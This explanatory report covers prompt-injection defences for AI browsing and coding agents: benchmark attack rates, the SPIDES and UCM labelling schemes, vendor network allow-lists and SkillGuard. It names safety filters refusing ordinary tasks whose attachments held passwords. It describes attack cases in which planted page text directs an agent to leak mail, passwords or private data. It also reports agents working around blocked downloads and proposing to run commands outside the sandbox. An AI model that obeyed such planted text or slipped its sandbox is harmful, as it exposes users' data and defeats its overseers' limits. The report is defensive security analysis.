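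The 2.3% also applies to real use only if the test environments are representative of what an agent encounters on the web, and nobody knows whether they are. The test is harder than real use in one respect, because the model always read the attack. But Anthropic's testers chose the attacks. Anthropic reused the September attacks from tests against the older Opus 4.7, so the September zeros on the newer models don't show what would happen if someone refined attacks against auto mode itself.

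An outside test has a similar limitation. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each in Claude Code with a browser attached, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 with auto mode on. But Trajectory Labs had also developed its attacks against Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, they succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the newer models, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to stop.

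### Other attacks, stronger attackers

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of attacks that people submitted in public competitions. In the July version, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, in 20.0%. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 3.1%. The Claude models ran without auto mode or probes, while the other companies' models may have had extra safeguards. A company can't assume that Anthropic's low rates apply to an agent built on another model, and a site list may still be worth the limits it puts on such an agent.

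Gray Swan keeps adding attacks to its benchmark. On the larger September version, the attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 4.8%, though part of the rise may be because the procedure now let an older model take over some requests. The rate for Fable 5.1 was 1.0% overall but 4.1% on tasks where it operated a computer through the screen, which are the part of the benchmark most like browsing.

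The browser tests also stopped at ten attempts, and more attempts can change the result a lot. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack got through 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic warns against relying on fixed attacks and cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), the best-known demonstration of the problem. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

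Anthropic replies that its test attackers have advantages real ones usually lack. They can practise on the exact scenarios in the test and try many times, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for a company's private system but less convincing for a browser extension that anyone with a paid plan can install, because an attacker can set up a fake shop and practise on their own copy of Claude. They wouldn't know what each victim had asked for, but they could easily guess a request such as comparing kettles.

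Anthropic's September results show that more training can make an automated attacker much more successful. Gray Swan had trained one on 40 coding scenarios, and it succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts. After longer training on more varied attacks, a new version succeeded in 90.93%. With the probes on, the rates were 0.39% and 18.21%, and the new attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker much stronger than a realistic one. The test covered coding and left out auto mode's action classifier, which might have stopped many of these attacks. Anthropic has published no comparable test of a browser agent with auto mode on.

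For someone comparing kettles on sites that hold little private data, auto mode still looks like a better choice than a site list, because a failure would do little harm and a list would block many of the shops they wanted to compare. A list looks better for an agent logged in to a payroll system, where one successful attack could expose every employee's bank details. A list that keeps the agent off outside websites works regardless of how much an attacker has practised, and payroll work seldom requires visiting an unfamiliar site. Anthropic recommends a restrictive allow-list for organisations that handle sensitive data.

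## SPIDES: a trusted list that sets limits instead of blocking sites

The same person may want an open agent for comparing kettles and a strict allow-list for running a payroll. SPIDES, published in October 2026, is meant to serve both needs with one list. The user names the sites they trust, but the agent can visit any other site too. The list determines what the agent may do on each site and what it may still do elsewhere after reading a page there.

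Several people who worked on FIDES and PRUDENTIA also worked on SPIDES, which extends the information-flow control in those systems to browsers. A click can open a menu or place an order, so SPIDES needs labels on the pages themselves.

### Labels on a shop page

The user's list has to include every site where the user has an account. Operators of listed sites label the elements of their pages, such as headings, reviews and buttons. Each label records whether the element is trusted and whether everyone may read it or only the user and certain origins. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

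*SPIDES* uses the example of a shop page with a price, a customer review and the user's saved card. If the shop is on the list, its labels would look like this:

| Element | Trusted? | Who may read it | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Yes | Everyone | The price |
| Customer review | No | Everyone | The name of a variable |
| Saved card | Yes | The user and the shop | The name of a variable |

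SPIDES also keeps a label for the agent's context, which is everything the model has read so far. At the start of a task, the context is labeled trusted and public.

Hidden values work as they do in FIDES. The agent can ask an isolated model about the review, for example whether the kettle leaks, and pass the answer to the user without reading it. This leaves the context's label unchanged, but the agent has to reveal the answer before basing its next step on it.

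When the agent reveals a value, the context takes on that value's restrictions and keeps the ones it already had, so its label can only get stricter. After the agent reveals the review, the context is untrusted, though everyone may still read it. If the agent then reveals the card, the context remains untrusted and only the user and the shop may read it.

### The two rules

Before each action, SPIDES checks one or both of two rules, which it adapts from FIDES.

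- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the action's input contains anything untrusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the site that receives the information is among the permitted readers of both the context and the input.

In symbols, permitted flow holds when

receiving origin ∈ readers(context) ∩ readers(input)

| What the agent does | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reads a page, waits or switches tabs | None |
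| Clicks, submits a form or opens an address on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| Does the same on any other site | Either rule |
| Fills in a field or picks an option without submitting, on any site | Either rule |
| Runs its own code in the page | Always blocked |

If an action breaks its rule, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

An action that can only send data needs to satisfy only one of the two rules, because a theft requires both an attacker's influence and a recipient who shouldn't have the data. An agent that has read nothing untrusted hasn't been influenced by an attacker, so SPIDES lets it send private data anywhere. Once it has read something untrusted, it can send data only to permitted readers.

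An agent that has read only the price on the shop page can press "Buy" without approval. Once it has revealed the review, it can still type into the shop's search box, but it needs approval to submit the search or buy the kettle.

### Using a site that nobody has vetted

In AssistantBench's gym task, the agent could open an unlisted gym's website, reveal the timetable and click through to next week. Opening the site would make the agent's context untrusted, so its clicks would fail the trusted-action rule. But the context would contain only public information, so permitted flow would allow them. The agent could then do the same for a second and a third gym.

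Suppose one of those pages contains a planted instruction to open the user's webmail and forward a message. The webmail is on the trusted list, so opening it requires trusted action, and SPIDES would stop and prompt the user. The gym's own site can't misuse the user's authority because the user has no account there, but it can still show a false timetable.

The same limit applies to legitimate actions. Adding a gym class to the user's calendar would need approval, and so would returning to the map site if it is on the list. Adding a site to an ordinary allow-list only gives the agent more freedom, whereas adding one to the SPIDES list protects the user's account on that site but causes more interruptions when the agent returns there from the open web.

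Buying a kettle from an unlisted shop would also need approval. The agent will have read untrusted text by the time it reaches the payment form, and the shop isn't among the card's permitted readers. Entering the card number would therefore break both rules. Chrome's agent also stops at payment, so SPIDES would be no more intrusive here.

SPIDES checks only the address the agent asks for, not any redirect that follows. This matters less than it would for a site list, because an agent that has read planted text needs approval to open an address on a trusted site. An attacker therefore can't easily use a trusted site's redirect to get data out.

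### UCM: masking without tracking

SPIDES builds on UCM, a simpler defence that only hides text, described in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). Zverev is also first author on *SPIDES*. UCM replaces anything a site's owner can't vouch for with a numbered placeholder. The agent can ask an isolated model about the hidden text, but it must specify the form of the answer in advance: yes or no, a number, a date, or one of up to ten options. An instruction to visit a web address doesn't fit any of these forms.

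Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a forum and a job board, and wrote 100 tasks for them. Half the tasks needed only trusted parts of the page, such as filtering an inbox for unread e-mails. The other half needed untrusted text, such as finding out how much the user had sent to a certain person. In both halves, agents completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it, with all three models they tested.

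The median task cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much with UCM, depending on the model and the half. The increase was larger for tasks that needed hidden text. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

They also tested agents on 41 kinds of GitLab task. The agents completed most of them, but four kinds were impossible because the answer had to be free text, such as the name of a project's top contributor. Once a user could approve free-text answers, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without a defence.

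WASP's original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so Nikolić and colleagues strengthened them by making the user's task depend on the text that contained the attack and by rewriting some attacks after they failed. The strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4 and never against UCM.

An attacker can still corrupt an answer, and UCM lets the agent act on it. Suppose the user wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the project names, so it has an isolated model check each name in turn for a match. If an attacker's project comes first and its name causes the model to report a false match, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project.

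### MicroNet: 28 sites and a worst-case attacker

SPIDES introduces MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, to compare defences. The sites include a shop, a social network and a search engine. The simulated user trusts 16 of the sites, including all those where the user has an account, and the researchers labelled every element on those 16.

The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which need information to cross between origins. In 15 tasks, the right action depends on something the agent has to read along the way. The benchmark also has 56 attacks, half designed to make the agent do something unauthorised and half designed to leak private data.

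In 50 of the attacks, the planted text is an instruction. For these, MicroNet tests the worst case, in which the agent's main model always obeys. As soon as the instruction reaches that model, the test software discards the model's choice and carries out the attacker's steps. The other six attacks plant false data, and the models respond to it as they normally would.

The attack rates therefore measure what a defence permits, and are a poor guide to how easily a model is fooled. Without a defence, 95.7% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a far higher rate than in Gray Swan's benchmark, where the model makes its own decisions.

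The researchers ran the benchmark five times with each of five models. They included SOPGuard, the system by Wang and colleagues that asks the user before data crosses between origins. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results among the models.

| Defence | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
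| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard missed many attacks because it doesn't check what happens within a single site. In one attack, a direct message on the social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery e-mail address into their public profile. The data never left the site, so SOPGuard didn't intervene, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address because the site was permitted to read it, but blocked the click on "Save changes" because the agent had read untrusted text. This stopped all 25 leaks.

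That protection works only if typing has no effect until the agent submits the text. Many online document editors save every keystroke, so an agent with a shared document already open could leak text by typing in it, without another click. SPIDES's reader labels wouldn't prevent this, because they name whole sites and can't distinguish a private document from a shared one on the same site.

All of UCM's failures came from the six attacks with false data, which succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. UCM+, the researchers' own extension of UCM, lets the isolated model write free text but never shows that text to the agent. It stopped every attack but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model, because the agent couldn't look at a hidden value even when the task required it.

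UCM's completion rates are much lower here than in the tests by Nikolić and colleagues, probably in part because the user couldn't approve free-text answers in MicroNet. That feature had restored full completion on GitLab.

### The cost in completed tasks

The ranges in the table hide a difference between models.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% |
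| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% |

With three of the models, SPIDES lowered completion by 5 to 11 points. It made almost no difference with Opus 5 and raised completion by 9 points with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked both Opus models on tasks with attachments that contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the attachments. That side effect is useful, but the drop of 5 to 11 points with the other models is a better estimate of how much the restrictions themselves lower completion.

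This is a much smaller loss than FIDES had on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. But SPIDES was tested with models two years newer, and its completion rates include tasks that needed the user's approval.

The 15 tasks that depend on what the agent reads look surprisingly easy. SPIDES completed 92.0% to 98.7% of them, compared with 58.0% to 81.5% of the other tasks. The benchmark used what *SPIDES* calls the "negative" version of each of the 15. If "negative" means that the condition for acting isn't met, an agent could pass by doing nothing, and the results would show little about tasks where it has to act on untrusted text.

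SPIDES also roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. The average task cost between $0.37 and $1.42 depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

### Nearly two approvals per task

SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. But SOPGuard let through more than half of the attacks, and needing fewer approvals because of weaker protection doesn't really make an agent more autonomous.

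The researchers therefore made a second comparison, in which agents had to ask the user for whatever extra approvals each defence needed to match SPIDES's security. An undefended agent, for example, had to ask before any consequential action once it had untrusted text in its context. Like Kolluri and colleagues, the researchers then measured how many tasks were completed with at most k approvals. When k was low, SPIDES generally completed the most.

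SPIDES also asks for approval of some cross-site transfers less often than SOPGuard. In one task, the agent had to check a discount on a deals site against the regular price in a shopping search engine, which meant carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, and SPIDES in four.

Even so, 1.84 approvals per task is a lot compared with PRUDENTIA, which needed about one for every eleven tasks on AgentDojo. The benchmarks are too different for a precise comparison, but part of the gap arises because SPIDES can't tell which browser clicks have consequences, so it treats every click on a trusted site as if it might place an order. *SPIDES* notes that tracking where the user is logged in would allow finer distinctions but is hard to do reliably.

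The reported attack rate of zero is based on a user who never approves a harmful request. In the tests, software acted as this user. It refused the attacker's fixed steps, and in attacks that planted false data, it asked GPT-5.6 Sol whether that data had influenced the action.

Real people are much less careful. In Anthropic's coding experiment, testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If half of all attacks on SPIDES led to an approval request, and users approved those requests at the same rate, about 43% of attacks would succeed. The one-half figure is invented, and SPIDES probably does better than this because the main model never sees most planted text. But much of the guarantee can still depend on the user.

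Clearer requests might help. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes early versions of this technique in the company's products, points out that a system with labels can show the user where untrusted data came from and who is about to receive private data. A user who sees that a stranger's review led the agent to propose a payment has something specific to judge. MicroNet didn't test whether this information makes people more careful.

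### Who writes the labels

SPIDES needs the operators of trusted sites to label their pages correctly. *SPIDES* argues that this adds little work, since many sites already provide similar information for screen readers.

The more finely the operator labels a site, the more work it takes. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, because one rule can cover every review. Labelling elements one by one is much slower. In *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an expert labelled a sample of page views this way, and each page view took about an hour. Unlike UCM, SPIDES also requires a list of permitted readers for each private element.

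Mistakes in trust labels have worse consequences than mistakes in accessibility labels. Nikolić and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong trust label by deliberately marking the one element that contained their attacks as trusted. Attack success rose from zero to 6%, still below the 17% for an undefended agent. But SPIDES's guarantee is meant to hold even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads. Under that assumption, one wrong label on an element that contains an attack gives the attacker control of the agent.

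Operators may also have reasons to label their pages dishonestly. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a discussion at the web's main standards body, records several examples. One participant said that a publisher that didn't want AI agents on its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another suggested that a shop could mark its real price as unsafe and offer agents a "safe" button that charged more. Putting only reputable sites on the trusted list doesn't fully solve this, because a shop that can be trusted with a customer's card may still prefer agents to read its sponsored products.

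Nikolić and colleagues compare trust labels to Content Security Policy, a way for a site to tell browsers which scripts they may run. The comparison isn't encouraging. Researchers described the policy in 2010, but only 21.9% of mobile home pages had one in 2025, according to CentralCSP's *State of the Web*. Report URI's *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026) examined 170,057 of these policies and found that 46.8% contained a setting that weakens the protection.

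These policies also matter to SPIDES directly. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, point out that advertising and analytics scripts often run under a site's own origin, with the same powers as the site's own code. In their tests of WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets websites offer tools to AI agents, a malicious script on the page could remove or replace the site's own tools every time. SPIDES takes its labels from the page, so a script like this could change those too. *SPIDES* leaves the problem to existing defences, including Content Security Policy.

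Some sites and services have begun to use simpler labels. Google (2026) asks developers who use WebMCP to flag tools that return text from outsiders and tools with serious effects, such as booking travel. But the flag for outsiders' text is only a hint. Google (2026) advises agent builders to mention the flag in the model's instructions, which the model can fail to follow.

According to Microsoft, GitHub's server for AI agents can label everything from a public project as public and untrusted, and everything from a private project as private and trusted. One label per project is easy to maintain, but it can't distinguish the owner's files from a stranger's comment.

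### Labels without the site's help

A language model could write the labels instead. Nikolić and colleagues removed all visible text from pages, so that planted instructions couldn't influence the result, and asked a model to identify the untrusted parts from the structure alone. The model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit, but missed about 7% of the kinds on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. These error rates are too high, because a single wrong label can break the guarantee.

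Prismata makes labelling errors less dangerous by limiting the labelling model's input. For each button or link, the model receives the user's task and only the page elements that enclose it. The model then classifies that button or link as necessary for the task or not. A malicious review elsewhere on the page can't affect the classification because it isn't in the input.

This works because web pages rarely place buttons inside text written by strangers. Villa and colleagues used language models to find about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 pages, and only 1.2% of those contained something an agent could click or fill in. In nearly all of these cases, an earlier part of the page, such as the heading "Reviews", indicated that untrusted text would follow. Prismata stops reading there and labels everything inside as untrusted.

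Villa and colleagues tested Prismata with GPT-5.4 mini against three kinds of fake pop-up. Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised task completion under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without attacks, completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Because completion rates were low, the test provides little evidence about longer tasks, which this agent mostly failed anyway.

Prismata works without any help from site operators, including on the small and unfamiliar sites where agents can be most useful. But its labels cover only who wrote an element and what the agent may do with it, not who may read private data, so Prismata could supply only part of what SPIDES needs.

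### Accounts that aren't on the list

SPIDES relies on the user to list every site where they have an account. If they forget an old pharmacy account, SPIDES treats their prescriptions as public. It also lets the agent click anything on the pharmacy's site after reading untrusted text, as long as the agent hasn't revealed private data from a listed site. Planted text on any page could then get the agent to cancel an order.

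People can easily forget an account. They sign in to many sites through Google or another service without choosing a password, and signing in to one part of a company's website can also sign them in to other parts. An agent would also break the assumption mid-task if it opened an account at an unlisted shop to buy a kettle.

Listing a site carelessly is also risky, because the operator of a listed site can mark an attacker's text as trusted. For example, if a user leaves a small gym they belong to off the list, the agent could be tricked into cancelling their membership, but if they list it, they rely on labels that the gym may have got wrong or never written.

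### The missing comparison with a plain allow-list

The researchers didn't test an ordinary site allow-list, though such lists are in use. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a preview of the agent in its Edge browser that could by default act only on a curated list of sites, unless the user approved another.

MicroNet's attacks allow a partial estimate of how well such a list would have worked. Eleven of the 56 attacks start on a website that the attacker controls. The other 45 start on trusted sites, 29 of them in text that users posted and 16 in embedded frames. A list of the 16 trusted sites would stop the first 11 attacks, about 20% of the total, plus any others that have to send data to an unlisted site. It would not stop the attack involving the recovery e-mail address, which never left the social network.

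It is harder to estimate how much usefulness the agent would lose under a plain allow-list, because the published task breakdown doesn't show how many tasks use the 12 unlisted sites. If few do, a plain list would preserve nearly all of the agent's usefulness on MicroNet, and the benchmark would be a poor test of SPIDES's main advantage, which is leaving unfamiliar sites open. Rerunning MicroNet with the agent confined to the 16 trusted sites would show how many tasks depend on that advantage.

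## Coding agents: network allow-lists in company use

Plain allow-lists are already common for coding agents, which write and test software. GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code all offer one.

A coding agent needs less of the web than a shopping agent. Most of its material is already in the project's repository, which stores the code and its past versions. When the agent goes online, it mostly downloads ready-made components from package registries (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python), fetches code from hosts such as GitHub, or reads documentation. Many thousands of projects use the same registries, so a vendor can offer one allow-list that suits most of its customers.

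*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) counted the sites needed for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark's own solutions used the network in only 36 tasks and needed 30 domains in total. By contrast, AssistantBench's answers came from more websites than it had tasks.

### What each product allows

The agents have quite different default network settings, according to their makers' current documentation. Claude Code has two rows because it can run on Anthropic's servers or on the user's computer.

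| Agent | Allowed at the start | Who can allow more | What happens at a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Package registries and similar sources | Organisation owners and, unless the owners forbid it, repository administrators | Copilot posts a warning with the address and the command |
| Codex in the cloud | Nothing while the agent works | Whoever configures the environment | The connection fails |
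| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries, code hosts and cloud services | The user, or an owner if the environment is shared | The connection fails |
| Claude Code on the user's computer, with its sandbox on | Nothing | The user, unless an administrator locks the list | Claude Code normally asks the user |

Copilot's default list covers registries for twelve programming languages, operating system packages and a few other sources. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (April 2026) announced that administrators could set the list for all of an organisation's repositories at once. Unless they do, each repository has its own settings, and the firewall can be turned off there.

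Codex first runs a setup script, with full internet access, to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes any passwords and keys stored for setup, and the agent starts work offline. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists three options for customers who want the agent online: an empty list to fill in themselves, a preset of 71 domains called "Common dependencies", or the whole internet. Customers can also block the types of request meant for sending or changing data.

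On a user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the commands Claude runs. It is off by default. When it is on, commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks each site's name against the allow-list.

None of these lists covers everything the agent does. GitHub warns that its firewall doesn't apply to setup steps or to MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools. Claude Code's built-in tool for reading web pages also runs outside the sandbox, under its own permission rules, so restricting commands to three domains doesn't limit the tool to those domains.

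### Installing a package from a site off the list

An agent fitting a statistical model in R may need a package from CRAN, the main archive of R packages. Codex's preset doesn't include CRAN, and GitHub doesn't name R among the languages covered by Copilot's list. CRAN was also missing from the version of Claude Code's cloud list that Davidovich and colleagues used.

Copilot's download would fail, and Copilot would add a warning to its pull request, the proposed change that a person reviews. A repository administrator could then add CRAN to the allow-list and run the task again, or install the package in a setup step, which the firewall doesn't check.

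With Codex, a developer who knows about the package beforehand can put it in the setup script. The script can download from any site, but a malicious package installed at that stage would have an open connection and the project's keys. If the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs the package, the download fails and the developer has to change the environment's settings.

The error message may not make the cause of a failed connection obvious. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, users report a bare "network unreachable" message, in one case with the allow-list switched on. Another user advised routing the program's requests through the proxy. Anthropic describes the same problem in Claude Code, where most database drivers ignore the proxy and so can't connect even to a permitted site. Adding domains to the list wouldn't help in such cases.

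In Claude Code's cloud version, the setup script also needs network access for its downloads, so CRAN has to be on the allow-list either way. Users can add it to the list for their own environment, and Anthropic says running sessions pick up the change within about a minute. In a shared environment, they have to ask an owner.

On the user's own computer, Claude Code pauses at the first connection to CRAN and asks whether to allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude names the site along with the command, and if the classifier approves, only that command can connect to the site. If an administrator has locked the list, the proxy blocks sites that aren't on it without requesting approval.

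Claude may then propose running the command again outside the sandbox. That would grant much more than access to CRAN, because the command would have no network or file limits. Administrators can turn these retries off, but the setting is separate from the one that locks the list.

Davidovich and colleagues observed agents in almost exactly this situation. One of their tasks needed an R package, and in 31 of 36 trials CRAN's main servers were off limits. The agents tried one mirror after another until they found the package in an operating system's repository, which was on the allow-list. They got the statistics right in nearly every trial. The allow-list had slowed them down, but all 36 trials failed because the agents had no administrator rights and had installed the package where only their own script could find it.

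### The cost in failed tasks and extra work

That experiment tested 12 coding agents under three kinds of limit. The researchers first removed administrator rights. They then added an allow-list of 205 domains, adapted from Claude Code's cloud default, along with read-only system folders and stricter limits on privileges. The table covers the 82 tasks still possible under all the limits.

| Outcome | No limits | No administrator rights | All limits, including the network list |
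|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights, before the network list was in place, lowered the success rate by 5.6 points. Adding the list and all the other restrictions lowered it by another 1.8. The network list alone ruled out one of the seven tasks that became impossible, because that task needed a file available only from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The researchers didn't test the list by itself, and some tasks ran into several limits at once, but the list alone seems to have prevented few tasks from being completed.

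This is surprising, because only 9 of the 30 domains in the benchmark's solutions were on the list. If agents had needed those exact sites, they would have failed many of the 36 online tasks. But many sites carry the same software packages, and everything the solutions used from the other 21 domains, except the Hugging Face file, was also available from a site on the list.

Finding a substitute for what the list blocks takes work. Among trials with complete records, the network list blocked about a quarter, an average of 10.5 times each. With all the limits in place, the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%, depending on the agent. The researchers also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the limits. The limits roughly tripled its median cost on both tasks, almost always because the agent built tools from source code or searched for replacement data.

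Some of this effort may come from poor error messages. The agents in the experiment didn't know about the limits and saw only ordinary errors. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes a similar problem at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent kept repeating commands that the sandbox had blocked. Once Cursor changed the error to name the limit that had blocked the command, the agent recovered far better and its benchmark results improved significantly.

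Agents sometimes stop at a block instead of looking for a way around it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, which stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs with a blocked path. In a different kind of run, one agent kept trying and sent seven requests. Stopping is safer, but an agent that stops at once would have missed the R package in the other repository.

### Fewer interruptions

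Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Without the sandbox, Claude Code asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Because the sandbox limits what a command can damage, Claude Code can run most commands without asking.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers were much less careful after 50 or more approval prompts. A session that once had 50 prompts would have about eight with the sandbox, so the user might keep reading them. But the 84% reduction in prompts comes from the file limits as well as the network list, and Anthropic hasn't reported how many tasks failed because of these restrictions.

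Cursor found a smaller gain, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Most of their remaining requests for permission are for internet access, so a good list of permitted domains could remove many of these interruptions.

A network allow-list can also stop some attacks that a filter would miss. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with a hidden request to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences didn't treat the request as suspicious because it came from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that only limits on the agent's environment, such as network controls, work in a case like this.

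### SkillGuard: permissions for add-ons

The best measurement of both attacks and completed tasks comes from *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which applies a different kind of allow-list to skills. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to teach an agent a new job. Each skill comes with a list of the permissions it needs, such as reading files or sending data to the web, and SkillGuard blocks any action the list doesn't include.

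A skill for editing Word documents, for example, needs to read and write files. If an attacker adds a "backup" step that sends the document to an outside server, SkillGuard blocks the step because the skill's list doesn't include sending data to the web.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills with three coding agents, each running one of its maker's smaller models. They disguised some attacks as a normal part of the job and made others obvious. Each cell gives the rate without SkillGuard, followed by the rate with it.

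| Agent | Tasks completed | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 97.6% → 78.0% | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% |
| Gemini CLI | 92.9% → 92.9% | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% |
| Claude Code | 70.7% → 70.7% | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% |
| All three | 87.1% → 80.6% | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% |

Across 124 runs in each condition, the overall fall in completed tasks came entirely from Codex. It completed 40 of 41 tasks without SkillGuard and 32 with it, a drop of one fifth, though Pan and colleagues call it a slight decrease. They suggest that the lists, which two researchers wrote by hand, sometimes left out a permission that Codex needed for its approach to the task. Codex also tended to make a new plan after each refusal, and its average running time nearly doubled.

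Codex also gained the most security, with 26 fewer successful attacks out of 100. Claude Code had little to gain because it often refused suspicious instructions anyway. It also sometimes failed to carry out an attack because it couldn't finish jobs with many steps, which also caused it to fail at ordinary tasks.

All of these runs contained a disguised attack, so they don't show how many tasks SkillGuard would block in normal use. The attack rates may be too high, because the test automatically approved every request for a permission on the skill's list, and a careful user might have refused some.

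Many of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill already had. One told an e-mail skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which takes the same permissions as sending any other message. Pan and colleagues recommend adding domains to the network permissions, so that an e-mail skill can contact only its own e-mail service. That would stop the skill from contacting an attacker's server, but it could still forward the inbox, because those messages leave through the approved service.

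### Sites where anyone can open an account

Domain lists for coding agents have the same weakness, because they control which company's servers an agent can reach but not whose account it reaches there. A developer's private repository and a stranger's public one are both on `github.com`. Claude Code's default cloud list also includes every address under Amazon's main cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage. If the agent follows planted instructions to send code to an attacker's account on one of these services, the list will not block the transfer.

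Because the connection is encrypted, the proxy can usually check where it goes but not what it carries, so allowing a domain opens the whole service (*Who Grades the Agent?*, 2026). Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can let data out.

In one case, an outside report to Anthropic showed that files could leave Cowork, the company's agent for office work, for a stranger's Anthropic account through Anthropic's own servers. Cowork can't run without those servers, so Anthropic couldn't remove them from the allow-list. It added a proxy that inspects these requests and accepts only those with the session's own credentials. The company now recommends treating each domain on a list as a "capability grant" that lets the agent do anything anyone can do on that domain.

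Some of the other products have settings that limit access further. Copilot's list can allow one folder on a site instead of the whole domain. In Claude Code's cloud version, a separate proxy handles GitHub and blocks programming requests for any repository that the user hasn't attached to the session. Codex can be set to allow only reading requests, which makes it harder to upload files, but data can still be sent out in a web address, as in the kettle review.

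Shared sites can also let bad material in. To show that their tasks were still possible, Davidovich and colleagues fetched one R package from a copy of CRAN on GitHub, and an AI model from copies that GitHub users had posted. They checked that these were identical to the originals, but an agent may skip this check. Blocking CRAN while allowing GitHub can therefore push an agent from the official source to a copy that a stranger may have altered.

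A company can avoid much of this by running its own package registry, which GitHub gives as an example of an addition to Copilot's list. If the company turns off the default list and allows only that registry, outsiders have no account there to receive stolen code. But someone has to keep the registry stocked, and the agent loses most of the substitutes that kept the 205-domain list from limiting it much.

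When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows the destinations it expects, blocks a few and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A second agent approves low-risk requests automatically. Codex can search the web only through saved copies of pages. The sample settings block `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text, so neither a tired developer nor the second agent can approve it by mistake. OpenAI adjusts these rules using logs of how often Codex runs into them, but it hasn't published the numbers.

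## Workplace assistants: lists kept by administrators

Programmers' agents can do most of their work with access to a few package registries and code hosts. Staff in sales, finance or recruitment want agents for more varied tasks, many of them in accounts that hold customer records or invoices. Their employer can ban the agents, list the sites they may use, or allow them on any site and monitor what they do. An administrator makes this choice for hundreds of people and may know little about their daily work.

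### Gartner's case for a ban

In December 2025 Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that Gartner objected to default settings that put the user's experience ahead of security, and lists five dangers. Information Security Buzz adds a sixth, leaks of company data to cloud systems. An allow-list of work sites would help with some of these dangers.

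| Danger | Would a list of work sites help? |
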